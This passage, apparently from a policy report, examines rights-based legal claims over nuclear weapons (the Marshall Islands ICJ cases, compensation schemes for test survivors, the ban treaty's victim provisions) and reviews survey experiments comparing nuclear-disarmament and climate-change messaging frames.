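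The United States, Britain and France had objected to the draft, arguing that the law of armed conflict governs the use of weapons in war. The United States added that the Committee cannot create obligations that governments never accepted. The Committee answered that human rights law and the law of armed conflict apply together. The governments are right that the Committee's comments do not bind them. The text also requires them to destroy stockpiles "in accordance with their international obligations", so a state that recognises no such obligation can say it already complies. The Committee had already condemned the production and possession of nuclear weapons in 1984, with no visible effect on any arsenal.

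The comment is most useful to test survivors, but treaties do not normally apply to earlier acts. The Covenant took effect in 1976, and the United States joined in 1992, 34 years after its last test in the Marshall Islands. Survivors can argue that contamination and secrecy are continuing breaches. This argument is plausible for withheld medical records but harder to make for the explosions themselves.

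### The Marshall Islands goes to court

In April 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states. It argued that they had broken the duty to negotiate disarmament, which it based on the Non-Proliferation Treaty and, for states outside that treaty, on customary law. It did not ask for compensation. The country's history as a nuclear test site gave it moral authority, but its claim concerned a duty owed to all states rather than the rights of particular islanders.

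Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, and the other six did not agree to appear. On 5 October 2016 the judges dismissed the remaining three cases without considering whether the three states had broken the law. They held that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed, because the three states could not have known that it was accusing them of a breach. India and Pakistan won by nine votes to seven, and Britain won on the president's casting vote after an eight-eight tie.

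The Marshall Islands had relied heavily on its speech at the Nayarit conference in February 2014, in which it said that nuclear-armed states were failing to meet their legal obligations. The Court found the statement too general and noted that Britain was absent, having boycotted the conference. Several dissenting judges thought this approach too formal, since the two sides plainly disagreed by the time they argued the case. A formal letter of complaint would probably have solved this problem, but in February 2017 Britain changed the terms on which it accepts the Court's jurisdiction. It now excludes cases about nuclear weapons unless the other four nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty also take part.

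A separate suit in the American courts failed in 2017, when an appeals court held that judges could not enforce the treaty's disarmament clause.

The UN Human Rights Council was more receptive. Although some nuclear-armed states expressed reservations, it agreed without a vote in October 2022 to give the Marshall Islands technical help with the human rights effects of its "nuclear legacy". Those states could accept this decision much more easily than a lawsuit over their arsenals, because it asked the UN to help a small country and did not require any of them to disarm. In 2024 the UN human rights office reported continuing harm to health, land and culture.

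### Who pays the survivors

National compensation laws differ mainly in what a claimant must prove.

| Scheme | Who pays | Who qualifies | What they receive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marshall Islands tribunal | United States, through a fixed fund | People present during testing who have a listed illness; owners of damaged land | Up to $125,000 for an illness, often paid only in part |
| US law since 2025: testing and uranium | United States | Uranium workers, test-site participants and people downwind who have a listed illness | $100,000 |
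| US law since 2025: weapons waste | United States | People with a listed illness who lived in certain parts of Missouri, Tennessee, Kentucky and Alaska | $50,000, or their medical costs if higher |
| French law of 2010, revised in 2026 | France | People who were near the test sites at set times and have a listed illness; now also relatives | An individually assessed sum |
| Ban treaty | The affected state, with help from others | People in its jurisdiction harmed by use or testing | Care and support, with no fixed sum |

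Congress passed the US Radiation Exposure Compensation Act, which included an apology, in 1990. The government paid $50,000 to people downwind of the Nevada tests, $75,000 to participants at test sites and $100,000 to uranium workers. By the time Congress let the law lapse in June 2024, more than 40,000 claimants had received about $2.6 billion. Congress revived it in July 2025, raised the payments for people downwind and extended their eligibility to much of the American West. This covered people downwind in New Mexico, where the first atomic explosion took place in 1945, for the first time. Claimants have until the end of 2027 to apply.

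American claimants need to show where they lived or worked, when, and that they have a listed disease. The government therefore pays some people whose cancers had other causes, but spends little on arguing about each case. In France, the 2010 bill before the Senate promised "full reparation", but officials could reject a claim if they thought the risk from the tests was negligible. Only about twenty people had obtained compensation when deputies voted to remove this ground for rejection, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais nucléaires en Polynésie*. France later replaced it with a minimum radiation dose. In 2024 the French compensation committee, CIVEN, recognised only 41 percent of the claimants who met the conditions of place, time and illness, according to its *Rapport d'activité 2024* (2025). CIVEN had paid €90.8 million since its creation.

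The French parliament broadened its compensation law for nuclear test victims on 1 December 2026. It removed the dose threshold and reopened rejected cases, but tightened some residence rules in Polynesia, according to Libnanews' *Essais nucléaires français* (2026). Both chambers had approved earlier versions unanimously. The government still tried to rewrite the bill on the final day and failed, according to LCP's *Indemnisation des victimes d'essais nucléaires* (2026). One reason may have been the cost, which Boursorama's *Essais nucléaires français en Algérie et en Polynésie* (2026) puts at a possible €2.3 billion over 10 to 20 years. France had compensated 1,545 people, and nearly 15,000 more could now qualify, according to ICAN's French branch in LABRATS's *France Pass Landmark Legislation* (2026).

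### The ban treaty's victim provisions

The ban treaty separates the duty to help from responsibility for the harm. Under Article 6, each member must give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to affected people in its jurisdiction, and take steps to clean up contaminated land. Under Article 7, members that can help should do so, and any member that has used or tested nuclear weapons is responsible for assisting the countries it affected. But the governments that carried out nearly all the tests have not joined.

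Kiribati, a poor island state where Britain and the United States exploded bombs, has therefore accepted duties to its own citizens under the treaty that neither of those countries has accepted. Negotiators chose this arrangement so that survivors could seek help before the testing states admit anything. But it also weakens the rights claim, because the state that owes the remedy did not cause the damage. Marshallese officials raised this concern, and the Marshall Islands voted for the treaty in 2017 but did not sign it in the years that followed.

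A trust fund would spread the cost, and members have discussed one since 2022. In 2023 they asked for recommendations on whether it was feasible, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *The obligation to cooperate with and assist other states parties*. In 2025 they asked for proposed terms, according to UNIDIR's *Steps Towards a Voluntary Trust Fund*. The United Nations (2025) reported that affected communities wanted the fund to put medical and psychological care first. They were also frustrated that most medical studies by the testing states remained classified, which had made proper treatment harder in some cases.

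When the members put off the fund in December 2026, they settled for a "voluntary mechanism on international cooperation and assistance", as the decision's title puts it, quoted in nuclear-news' *Exciting conclusion to the Nuclear Ban Treaty review* (2026). *TPNW First Review Conference 2026* (Perera, 2026) reports that a committee will continue work on the fund and that a UN database will match requests for help with offers. The members next meet in late 2028. Survivors will be able to send requests, but until donors commit money, they have no assurance that anyone will pay.

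### Can rights law reach a future catastrophe?

Climate change is a test case, because much of its harm also lies in the future. Law students from the Pacific began campaigning in 2019 for an opinion from the International Court of Justice, and Vanuatu's government took the campaign to the UN General Assembly. In July 2025 the court held unanimously that states must take all reasonable steps to prevent significant harm to the climate, including by regulating companies, and that human rights law requires them to protect the environment on which people's rights depend. A state that fails to meet these obligations may have to stop the harmful conduct and pay full reparation, if the injured party can show a sufficiently direct causal link.

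The judges could rule before the worst damage occurred. They measured risk by the likelihood and severity of harm, which could help anyone concerned about unlikely but huge disasters. They also drew on the Court's 1996 nuclear opinion, which had recognised a general duty to respect the environment of other states.

Climate change still fits a rights claim far better than nuclear war does. Emissions happen every day, scientists can measure them, and people are already losing land and crops. Nearly every government has joined climate treaties under which the judges could treat 1.5°C of warming as the agreed limit. Nuclear-armed states have accepted no comparable limit on the risk from their weapons. To find Britain in breach, a judge would have to settle the argument over deterrence.

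A narrower claim about accidents has better prospects. *General Comment 36* asks states to protect people against accidental use, which officials cannot defend as deterrence. A court or UN committee could examine a government's safeguards against false alarms and unauthorised launches without first deciding whether it should own nuclear weapons. Secrecy would make those safeguards hard to check, and a successful claim would make the arsenal safer without reducing it.

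### Paying for the past and keeping the weapons

The main weakness of the rights frame as a case for disarmament is that a government can compensate people for past harm and keep its weapons. In July 2025, the US Congress passed a large budget act that revived compensation for people harmed by nuclear weapons and also provided billions of dollars for nuclear forces, including about $2 billion for a new sea-launched nuclear cruise missile. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who led the campaign for compensation, voted for the act. France is likewise building new missile submarines while it compensates people harmed by its tests.

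Advocates reply that recognition creates a constituency that outlasts a single law. In *Nuclear Weapons Justice*, the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that supports abolition, calls relationships with previously excluded communities one of the best chances for success. The European Leadership Network commentary *Changing the nuclear narrative* (2022) likewise recommends building campaigns around people already harmed, since an existential threat feels distant. Neither group shows that such a constituency has reduced an arsenal.

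Survivors have influenced compensation and diplomatic language. Mereana Reid Arbelot, a deputy from French Polynesia, helped lead the inquiry behind France's new law. The May 2026 draft from the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference mentioned the harm from nuclear testing for the first time, and ICAN credited affected communities and other campaigners, Inter Press Service reported. The conference failed, so governments never adopted the draft. Representation in the legislature that controls the money seems to matter more than the strength of the legal claim. Missouri has senators and French Polynesia has deputies, while the Marshall Islands has no vote in Congress.

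Kazakhstan is the best case for the constituency argument. In 1989, after radioactive gas escaped from underground Soviet tests, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov founded a mass movement, Nevada-Semipalatinsk, whose name linked people near the American and Soviet test sites. The Soviet Union held its last test at Semipalatinsk in October 1989, and Kazakhstan closed the site in August 1991. It then gave up the more than 1,000 nuclear warheads left on its territory after the Soviet collapse. The movement strongly influenced the end of testing, but its part in the decision to give up the warheads is less certain, because Moscow controlled their use and Western governments offered aid and security assurances in return.

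American survivors also stopped Divine Strake, a Pentagon plan to set off 700 tons of conventional explosive at the Nevada test site. The Pentagon cancelled it in 2007 after people downwind protested that the dust might carry old fallout. Many of the protesters lived in Utah, where Northrop Grumman is now developing the next American land-based nuclear missile.

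## Tests of nuclear messages on the public

Nuclear campaigns usually give people several reasons at once, so it is hard to tell which reason changed people's minds. Survey experiments can test each reason separately, but researchers have mostly tested arguments against disarmament and arguments about using nuclear weapons. They have done much less to compare the messages that advocates choose between. Official criticism of the ban treaty had one of the largest effects, cutting Americans' support for it by nearly 20 percentage points.

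### The advocates' own research

In 2016 the FrameWorks Institute, an American organisation that studies how people understand social issues, tried to find out why the public paid so little attention to nuclear weapons. *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (Fond, Volmert and colleagues, 2016) reports on interviews with 20 "influencers", who were leaders in technology, entertainment, finance or communications, and 32 people on the streets of Brooklyn and Chicago. The interviews with influencers lasted about an hour and a half each, and the street interviews lasted 10 to 15 minutes.

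Both groups already connected the word "nuclear" with danger, so warnings added little. They tended to see nuclear war as a problem of the 1980s and to leave it to governments. They liked the idea of abolition but did not believe it could happen. One person answered "unicorns and rainbows" when asked what a peaceful world would mean. Reductions seemed difficult but possible. Fond and colleagues therefore advise campaigners to start with reductions, explain how disarmament would work and present it as progress. They advise against crisis talk, stories about mad dictators and examples from history.

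Interviews like these show how people reason, but not whether a different message would change their reasoning. None of the 52 interviewees read a test message, and only five called themselves conservative. Some said they no longer saw Russia as a threat, which fewer Americans would say now that Russia has invaded Ukraine. Fond and colleagues acknowledge that their advice needs testing, and list whether talking about danger backfires as an open question.

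The Nuclear Threat Initiative's (NTI) research in 2021 included 90-minute interviews and randomised trials of content with more than 10,000 people. Nearly 80 percent of people in the research preferred a world without nuclear weapons, but only half could imagine it ever happening. NTI's *Rewriting the Narrative on Nuclear Weapons* (2025), a guide produced with the disarmament funder Ploughshares, draws on this work and on new focus groups and message tests. It recommends telling people that every step to reduce the nuclear threat brings closer the "safe and sustainable future we all deserve", and appealing to five values: courage, optimism, agency, sustainability and security. Like FrameWorks, NTI warns against opening with disarmament, because most people then become sceptical and may think the speaker naive.

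The two organisations disagree about whether messages should mention past progress. In its suggested text, NTI says that people spoke up at the height of the Cold War arms race, and that the world's stock of warheads then fell from 70,000 to about 12,000. NTI found that evidence of past progress was new to most people and made further progress believable. FrameWorks feared that such examples would confirm the impression that the problem was over, though each organisation could be right about different listeners.

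According to NTI, its message did best at raising people's interest, the priority they gave the issue and how likely they said they were to act. People who say they are likely to act may not do so. The message also combines several frames, so even a strong result for the whole message would not show which part had persuaded people. NTI promises security and sustainability, and in the longer version adds that the United States plans to spend almost $2 trillion on nuclear weapons, money that could go to veterans, roads or health care.

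### Official criticism of the ban treaty

The evidence on opponents' messages is better. After governments adopted the ban treaty in 2017, American officials tried to discredit it. *Antinormative Messaging, Group Cues, and the Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Herzog, Baron and Gibbons 2022) tested whether the officials' arguments worked on the public. In its survey of 1,219 Americans, about 65 percent of those who read no criticism supported eliminating nuclear weapons through the treaty. Other respondents first read an official objection or a "group cue", a claim about what people like them thought.

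Every argument reduced support for the treaty. The objections that it would harm security and that it was a weak institution each cut support by nearly 20 percentage points, to below half. The difference between these two effects was not statistically significant, so an official could apparently reduce support as much by calling the treaty unworkable as by calling it dangerous. The objection that the treaty would damage existing norms had less effect.

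None of the messages did much to change people's opposition to nuclear weapons themselves. Respondents could dislike the weapons and still conclude that this treaty was a bad way to get rid of them. This helps a government that wants to keep its arsenal, because it does not have to persuade anyone that the weapons are good. For campaigners, it suggests that more pictures of burned cities would not answer the criticism that reduced support for the treaty. They would need to explain convincingly how governments could verify disarmament and what would protect the country in the meantime.

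Daarstad, Park and Balogh (2023), in *A comment on Herzog, Baron, and Gibbons (2022)*, reanalysed the original data and reproduced the main result. They found no coding errors that undermined it. They also found that security objections had more effect on women's support and institutional objections had more effect on men's. Because the reanalysis used the same respondents, it doesn't show whether other Americans would react similarly in another year.

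The experiment also gave critics an advantage they would not have in a real debate, since no supporter of the treaty answered them. Respondents read the government's own arguments, so its authority may have contributed to the effect. Most people probably knew little about the treaty beforehand, so a 65 percent majority that formed in a survey after a short introduction may be easy to break up.

An earlier experiment in Japan turned out very differently. Baron, Gibbons and Herzog (2020), in *Japanese Public Opinion, Political Persuasion, and the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, surveyed 1,333 people in August 2019. Everyone read a paragraph explaining the treaty. One group of 260 then said whether Japan should join, and 75 percent said yes, 17.7 percent said no and the rest were undecided. Each of the other four groups first read one argument against joining:

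- The treaty might undermine the American nuclear umbrella that protects Japan.
- It had no effective means of verifying disarmament.
- It might damage the norms established by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.
- An invented 74 percent of people who had answered other questions as the respondent had did not support it.

Support stayed between 72 and 75 percent in every group, and none of the differences from the first group was statistically significant. Even among supporters of the governing Liberal Democratic Party, 72 percent of those who read no criticism wanted Japan to join.

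The security argument should have been at least as powerful in Japan, which is near North Korea and has no nuclear weapons. The most likely explanation for its weaker effect there is that Japanese respondents already had firmer opinions. They grow up learning about Hiroshima and Nagasaki, survivors campaign publicly, and news outlets cover the bombings every August. If this explanation is right, years of public discussion may protect support for disarmament better than any single message. Two countries are too few to establish this, and campaigners elsewhere cannot reproduce Japan's history.

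Baron and colleagues concluded that Japan's leaders could not avoid dealing with the treaty and would have to act to restore their credibility on disarmament. Seven years after the survey, the government still refused even to observe the treaty's review conference.

### When people hear both sides

In January 2022 the polling firm YouGov tested a more balanced debate on 1,000 Americans, asking them about two agreements. The Iran deal of 2015 limited Iran's nuclear activities in return for relief from sanctions, and the United States left it in 2018. Under the AUKUS partnership, the United States and Britain are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines, which will not carry nuclear weapons. Respondents gave their opinion of each agreement, read arguments for and against it, and answered again. The researchers randomly divided them into four groups, which read about different themes.

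| Theme of the arguments | Change in support for the Iran deal (percentage points) |
| --- | --- |
| Merits of the agreement itself | −8 |
| Effects on alliances | −4 |
| Effects on American security | −9 |
| Whether Iran could be trusted | −7 |

The differences between these four results were not statistically significant, but with about 250 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect of theme. Only the arguments about alliances had a significant effect on views of AUKUS. They lowered support by four points, and the people who stopped supporting it moved to "don't know" rather than to opposition.

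Support for the Iran deal fell after people read a balanced debate about it. In the group that read about security, 87 percent of the deal's original supporters found the argument in favour convincing, but 63 percent also found the argument against it convincing. People who already opposed the deal were the least likely to change their minds. Every group read some arguments, so there was no control group, and some of the decline might have come from asking people the same question twice.

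In 2025, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, who have studied American opinion on nuclear weapons for over a decade, tested competing arguments about whether the United States should use nuclear weapons in a conflict. CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion* reports that counter-arguments largely cancelled the effects of most messages. The exception was the argument that American use might set a precedent and encourage other countries to use nuclear weapons against the United States or its allies. Legal and moral arguments had much smaller effects.

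The argument that survived is about national security. It concerns Americans' own future safety and was apparently new to many of them. This may discourage humanitarian campaigners, but the question was about using the weapons in a war, when respondents were already thinking about military danger. The result doesn't show that a precedent argument would beat a moral one in a debate about compensating test survivors or joining a treaty.

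Some arms control measures keep public support after people hear both sides. Voice of the People, an American organisation that consults the public on policy, gave respondents background information and arguments for and against arms control. Afterwards 75 percent wanted the United States to keep its moratorium on nuclear test explosions, as did 72 percent of Republicans. The moratorium has been in place since the 1990s, so supporting it may have felt less risky than supporting something new.

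### Nuclear winter and support for retaliation

In *Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, Ingram (2023) directly tested an environmental message on an online sample of 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half the respondents in each country answered questions about nuclear winter and then looked for a minute at two infographics based on the famine estimates by Xia and colleagues. The infographics explained how soot could block sunlight and how many people might starve. Respondents also learned that scientists disputed the scale.

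All respondents then read two invented news stories set in July 2023. In the stories, Ukraine fires 40 missiles into Russia, and Russia responds by exploding three 15-kiloton nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. Before the Russian attack, one expert calls for a nuclear response to any Russian strike, another for conventional intervention and a third for negotiation. After reading the stories, respondents rated five possible Western responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

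About 21 percent of people in each country who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike, compared with 17.5 percent of Americans and 18 percent of Britons who had. The difference was only three to four percentage points. Ingram reports relative falls of 16 and 13 percent, but his counts give about 17 and 14 percent. He also calls the results statistically significant. In a standard test on his counts, they are significant at the usual 95 percent level when the two countries are combined, but not in either country alone.

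Ingram also emphasises a fall of about a third among voters for the parties then in government, the American Democrats and British Conservatives. His figures can be used to compare these voters with everyone else.

| Respondents who supported a nuclear strike | Not shown infographics | Shown infographics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US Democrats | 96 | 66 |
| Other Americans | 62 | 65 |
| British Conservatives | 38 | 27 |
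| Other Britons | 119 | 108 |

The entire American decline came from Democrats. The message may persuade only people already inclined to trust climate science, or Democrats may have taken it as a reason to back a cautious president. The result could also be partly chance, since comparing enough subgroups will usually turn up one with a large effect. The experiment is reasonable evidence that one minute of information about nuclear winter can slightly reduce support for retaliation. The researchers did not ask participants whether they wanted fewer nuclear weapons, or survey them again later.

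Other research suggests that people object to nuclear weapons for reasons beyond the number of deaths they cause. In an American experiment by David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin, respondents compared military strikes that differed in weapon, expected civilian deaths and chance of success. They preferred strikes that killed fewer civilians, even if the mission was somewhat less likely to succeed. But Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?* reports that nuclear strikes were also the least popular when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Chemical and biological weapons ranked just above them. This fits the humanitarian campaigners' belief that a weapon can carry a stigma of its own. It also means that the public would still have some objection to nuclear weapons if they were smaller or more accurate.

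### Does fear strengthen the case for deterrence?

Some disarmament advocates worry that frightening people helps supporters of nuclear deterrence. Harrington, Gheorghe and Fink (2017), in *What arguments motivate citizens to demand nuclear disarmament?*, give the fullest version of this argument. Supporters and opponents of deterrence agree that a nuclear attack would be appalling. People who hear how appalling it would be will want to know what prevents it, and the most familiar answer is that their country's nuclear weapons deter attack. A campaigner who warns that North Korea's leader is irrational may therefore persuade listeners that their country needs a stronger arsenal.

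Another problem with fear, according to Harrington and colleagues, is that it gets people to act only while an attack seems imminent. When none comes, people go back to other concerns. The expense and harm of an arsenal, by contrast, are already present. The United States spent $5.8 trillion on nuclear weapons between the early 1940s and the mid-1990s, and the work left contaminated land and sick people. Harrington and colleagues expect arguments about this present expense and harm to hold the public's attention for longer, because voters can compare them with spending on schools or roads.

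This argument is plausible, but nobody has properly tested it. Harrington and colleagues compared arguments by reasoning about them, not by running an experiment. A real test would randomly assign people to read about a nuclear attack, about present costs or about neither. It would measure support for keeping nuclear weapons as well as support for disarmament, since the claim is that fear makes people more likely to support keeping them. Researchers would also have to follow up some months later to see who had written to a legislator or joined a group.

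The indirect evidence is mixed. The FrameWorks interviewees moved easily from danger to deterrence, and many preferred not to think about nuclear war. Harrington and colleagues also cite polls in which people were less willing to reduce nuclear arsenals when they saw threats to security growing. But support for a nuclear strike fell when people saw Ingram's infographics, which described billions of people starving. That result counts only partly against the argument, because someone can oppose using nuclear weapons and still want their country to have them.

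People may also believe in deterrence without feeling safe. Smeltz, Kafura and Weiner, in *Majority in US Want to Learn More about Nuclear Policy*, found that Americans credited their arsenal with deterring attacks but were less sure how it affected their own safety. A frightening message could push such people toward or away from deterrence, depending on the remedy it offers. Large protest movements have grown when many people were afraid, as the nuclear freeze campaign did in the early 1980s. This is consistent with Harrington and colleagues' account, since the danger then seemed close, but it makes a blanket rule against using fear hard to defend.

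The argument from cost has a weakness too. A government can respond by building a cheaper arsenal or by claiming that the present one is good value compared with conventional forces. Voters who care mainly about the money also have no particular reason to object once the weapons have been paid for.

### Support for a ban and for the bomb

Many people support both disarmament and nuclear weapons, although most of these studies treat the two views as opposites. In June 2023 researchers surveyed 27,250 people in 24 countries. A strong majority in every country supported the ban treaty, and support was about 75 percent in countries that rely on American nuclear protection. Yet in eight countries a majority also wanted their own government to acquire nuclear weapons or, in India's case, to build more.

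| Country | Want their country to build nuclear weapons, or more of them |
| --- | --- |
| Egypt | 85% |
| Saudi Arabia | 79% |
| India | 75% |
| South Korea | 69% |
| Turkey | 66% |
| Indonesia | 62% |
| Taiwan | 60% |
| Nigeria | 56% |

These majorities must overlap. If three-quarters of South Koreans support the treaty and 69 percent want a national bomb, at least 44 percent support both. Indonesia and Nigeria have even ratified the treaty.

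Some respondents may have carelessly agreed with whatever the survey proposed, but the pattern also appeared among people with graduate degrees and people who worked in policy. A respondent could reasonably want every country to disarm but also want protection from a neighbour that has not yet done so. Others may want disarmament mainly for their enemies. The survey cannot separate these reasons. It drew its samples online, so it probably missed many people in poorer countries who lack reliable internet access.

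A poll showing that three-quarters of a population supports a ban is therefore weak evidence that they would resist a government that wanted nuclear weapons. Moral objections also depend on the circumstances. Across the 24 countries, 45 percent of respondents strongly disagreed that using nuclear weapons could be morally justified, but 53 percent would approve of the United States using them after a conventional attack on one of its allies.

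Public support for nuclear retaliation depends heavily on the question's wording and the alternatives offered. A majority in every country, including Britain and the United States, approved of American nuclear retaliation after a nuclear attack on an ally. Five months earlier, fewer than one in five of Ingram's British and American respondents had supported a nuclear strike on Russia. Ingram's question concerned Ukraine, which was not a formal ally. He warned respondents that the more forceful responses risked a wider nuclear war, and he let them choose sanctions, which 84 percent of the British and 78 percent of the American respondents supported.

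## Climate change: experiments that compare the frames directly

Climate researchers have often compared frames directly, which most nuclear experiments have not done. Climate change harms health, ecosystems and people's rights, and it may cause conflict, so an experimenter can describe the same problem in any of these ways and ask people to support the same policy each time. An early experiment seemed to show that a health frame worked better than a security frame. Most later experiments found that the choice of frame made little difference to average support for climate policy, although it may change who supports it.

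### Hope and anger

In December 2010, researchers randomly assigned 1,127 American adults to read one of three news articles about climate change. The articles had the same structure and were all about 610 words long, but one described climate change as a danger to ecosystems, another as a danger to public health and the third as a danger to national security. Each also explained how acting on climate change would help. Respondents then clicked on the sentences that made them hopeful and those that made them angry.

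The health article produced the most hope and the least anger, the security article produced the least hope and the most anger, and the environmental article fell in between, as McCright, Charters and colleagues (2016) summarise in *Examining the Effectiveness of Climate Change Frames*. The researchers had sorted respondents into six groups by their views on climate change, and the security article angered the two most sceptical groups, the "Doubtful" and the "Dismissive". *The Impact of Message Source on the Effectiveness of Communications* (Bolsen, Palm and Kingsland, 2019) describes this anger as unexpected. Many communicators had assumed that conservatives would welcome a military argument. The two groups were angriest at the sentences about the Pentagon's view that global warming threatened national security and the claim that limiting it would be a "win-win". Perhaps they felt that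 the article was using their concern for national security to promote a cause they rejected.

Only about 110 members of the two sceptical groups read the security article, so this is weak evidence of a backlash. The hope is also hard to interpret. More than half of the people who read the health article were hopeful about the same sentence, which proposed redesigning towns to make walking, cycling and public transport easier. They may have liked the remedy without caring much about the health argument, and an article on national security could have proposed the same redesign as a way to use less oil. The most important limitation is that the experiment's main outcome was emotion, and people who feel hopeful about a proposal like this can still oppose other climate policies, such as a carbon tax.

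### Small effects on policy support

Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple re-framing unlikely to boost public support for climate policy*, measured support directly in two experiments with a total of 1,664 Americans. They justified climate policy by the climate risks it would reduce, its economic benefits, the stronger communities it would build or better health. None of the alternatives did significantly better than the usual argument about climate risk at raising support for government policies, intentions to change personal behaviour or willingness to campaign as citizens. The same was true among climate sceptics, whom new justifications are supposed to win over. Parts of the experiments reused the wording of an earlier study that had found an effect.

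Bernauer and McGrath think most Americans were already "pre-treated", meaning they had heard so many claims about climate change that one more paragraph could add little. They expect larger effects among people who know little about the subject or have weak opinions. They advised policymakers to keep climate risk as the main justification, since changing it would take money and attention for an uncertain gain. They did not test a security frame.

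Singh and Swanson (2017), in *How issue frames shape beliefs about the importance of climate change policy*, compared security, human rights and environmental frames. In March 2015 they recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and obtained 1,053 usable responses. One group read nothing. The others read a paragraph about one of the three subjects, and half of them also saw its official source, which was the Department of Defense for security, the United Nations refugee agency for human rights and the National Academy of Sciences for the environment. Everyone then rated the importance of climate policy from 0 to 10.

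People who read nothing gave an average rating of 7.14, and none of the six versions raised that figure significantly. But each group had only about 150 people. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is plausible on such a scale, an experiment this size would often miss an effect smaller than about 0.7 points. Singh and Swanson caution that they cannot conclude there was no effect.

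The paragraphs also overlapped more than their labels suggest. The security text mentioned hunger, poverty, disease and refugees, while the human rights text ended with conflict over scarce resources. The human rights text described people displaced by disasters but did not identify a government that had wronged them or a remedy they were owed, which makes it closer to a humanitarian appeal. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the public would respond to the kind of claim that nuclear test survivors or climate litigants bring.

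Republicans who read a paragraph with its source named rated climate policy about 1.5 to 2.0 points lower than Republicans who read nothing. The difference was largest for the National Academy of Sciences' environmental paragraph, which was mostly an argument that the Earth is warming, a claim many Republicans disputed. However, Mechanical Turk samples lean towards Democrats, so each group probably included few Republicans.

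### Adding an opponent

In early 2014, McCright and colleagues asked 1,591 Mechanical Turk respondents to read an invented news article. Four versions gave detailed arguments for cutting emissions, based on the economy, national security, public health or a Christian duty to care for God's creation. The control version only mentioned a scientific report and calls for action. To test the frames against an opposing message, the researchers gave half of the respondents an article that ended with a 142-word passage denying climate change.

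Respondents rated how cutting emissions would affect the economy, national security, health and the care of creation, from 1 (extremely negative) to 7 (extremely positive). The table compares people who read each argument with people who read the control article without the denial passage.

| Argument for cutting emissions | Change in the matching belief | Change when denial followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
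| Good for the economy | +1.16 | +0.83 |
| Good for national security | +1.00 | +0.66 |
| Good for public health | +0.36 | +0.21 (not significant) |
| A Christian duty | +0.12 (not significant) | +0.47 |

On this measure security did much better than health, and about two-thirds of its effect remained when denial followed. (The odd result for the Christian argument came entirely from people with no religion, and McCright and colleagues suspect it is an accident of the sample.) But the measure is narrow, since it shows only that respondents who read that cutting emissions would help national security then agreed with that claim. The arguments had almost no effect on four broader measures, including belief in human-caused climate change and support for cutting emissions. The only exception was that the economic argument raised support for cutting emissions.

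The denial passage lowered all four broader measures. The regression results imply that it reduced support for emissions cuts by about 0.64 of a point among self-described extreme conservatives and 0.28 among moderates, with no reduction among the extremely liberal. The passage was short, yet it shifted opinion when several longer ones favouring climate action had not. It always came last, which may have increased its effect. It also attacked the evidence for climate change rather than the argument about health or security. Governments that defend nuclear weapons seldom deny that a nuclear war would be catastrophic, so this experiment cannot show which arguments would remain persuasive against the different counter-frame they use.

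### Why a study in five countries disagreed

Dasandi, Graham and colleagues (2022), in *Positive, global, and health or environment framing bolsters public support*, reached a more encouraging conclusion. In October 2020 they surveyed 7,512 people in Britain, China, Germany, India and the United States. Each respondent saw five pairs of short statements about climate change and, for each pair, chose the one that would make them more likely to support policies to tackle it. The researchers randomly varied four features of the statements:

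- The theme was health, the environment, the economy or migration.
- The statement described either a threat from climate change or an opportunity from tackling it.
- The effects fell on the respondent personally, the community, the country or the world.
- They happened now, by 2030 or by 2050.

Environmental statements did better than average in all five countries. Health statements did too, except in Germany, where the result was not statistically significant. Migration statements did worse than average everywhere, and economic statements made no significant difference. Among people who were unconcerned about climate change, health statements still helped, mainly in China and the United States, while environmental statements put off unconcerned Americans.

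In these results, each theme's score is the share of times that respondents chose a statement with that theme. They had to choose one statement from every pair, so the four themes' scores must average 50 percent. If respondents liked health, the environment and the economy equally but chose migration statements only 40 percent of the time, the other three themes would each score about 53 percent, even without persuading anyone. Dislike of migration probably explains some of the gains for health and the environment, but it can't explain all of them, because the economic theme should then have gained too.

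The question respondents were asked matters more. Dasandi and colleagues had them predict which statement would make them more supportive, and acknowledge that this measures how effective a message seems rather than how effective it is. Respondents could not answer that they opposed climate policy. A woman whose support for a carbon tax is six out of seven whatever she reads may still prefer a statement about clean air to one about migration, and choose it every time. This design would correctly record a clear preference for the health theme. Bernauer and McGrath gave different texts to different people and compared their support, so their design would correctly record no effect.

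Timing and place may also have contributed. The survey took place during the COVID-19 pandemic, when health was a widespread concern, and four of the five countries were outside the United States, where Bernauer and McGrath did their research. A campaigner choosing between two leaflets can reasonably use these results, but they are much weaker evidence that either leaflet would turn opponents into supporters. They also don't show whether a health frame works better than a security frame, because none of the statements was about security.

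### The messenger

The same message can have different effects depending on who delivers it. In July 2018, Bolsen and colleagues showed 1,850 Mechanical Turk respondents an appeal for energy efficiency and renewable energy. One version warned that climate change would drive migration and could cause wars over land or water, and the other warned of coastal flooding, droughts and wildfires. Each version came from military leaders, climate scientists, Republican leaders, Democratic leaders or no named source, making ten groups of about 185 people.

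Each warning from military leaders made respondents more likely to see climate change as a threat to national security, but even their security warning did not increase support for laws promoting renewable energy. When Republican leaders gave the security warning, belief that human-caused climate change is a hoax fell by nearly half a point. Support for the laws also seemed to rise, but the evidence was weak.

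Surprisingly, respondents were less likely to support the laws, or to believe that climate change was happening, when the security warning came from climate scientists than when it had no stated source. Respondents may have thought that scientists should not be discussing wars. Scientists did not make the environmental warning more persuasive either, although it was about their own subject.

The environmental warning increased Republican respondents' belief in the danger when it came from Republican leaders, but made them more likely to call climate change a hoax when it came from Democratic leaders. Democrats hardly reacted to the source, mainly because most of them already agreed with the message.

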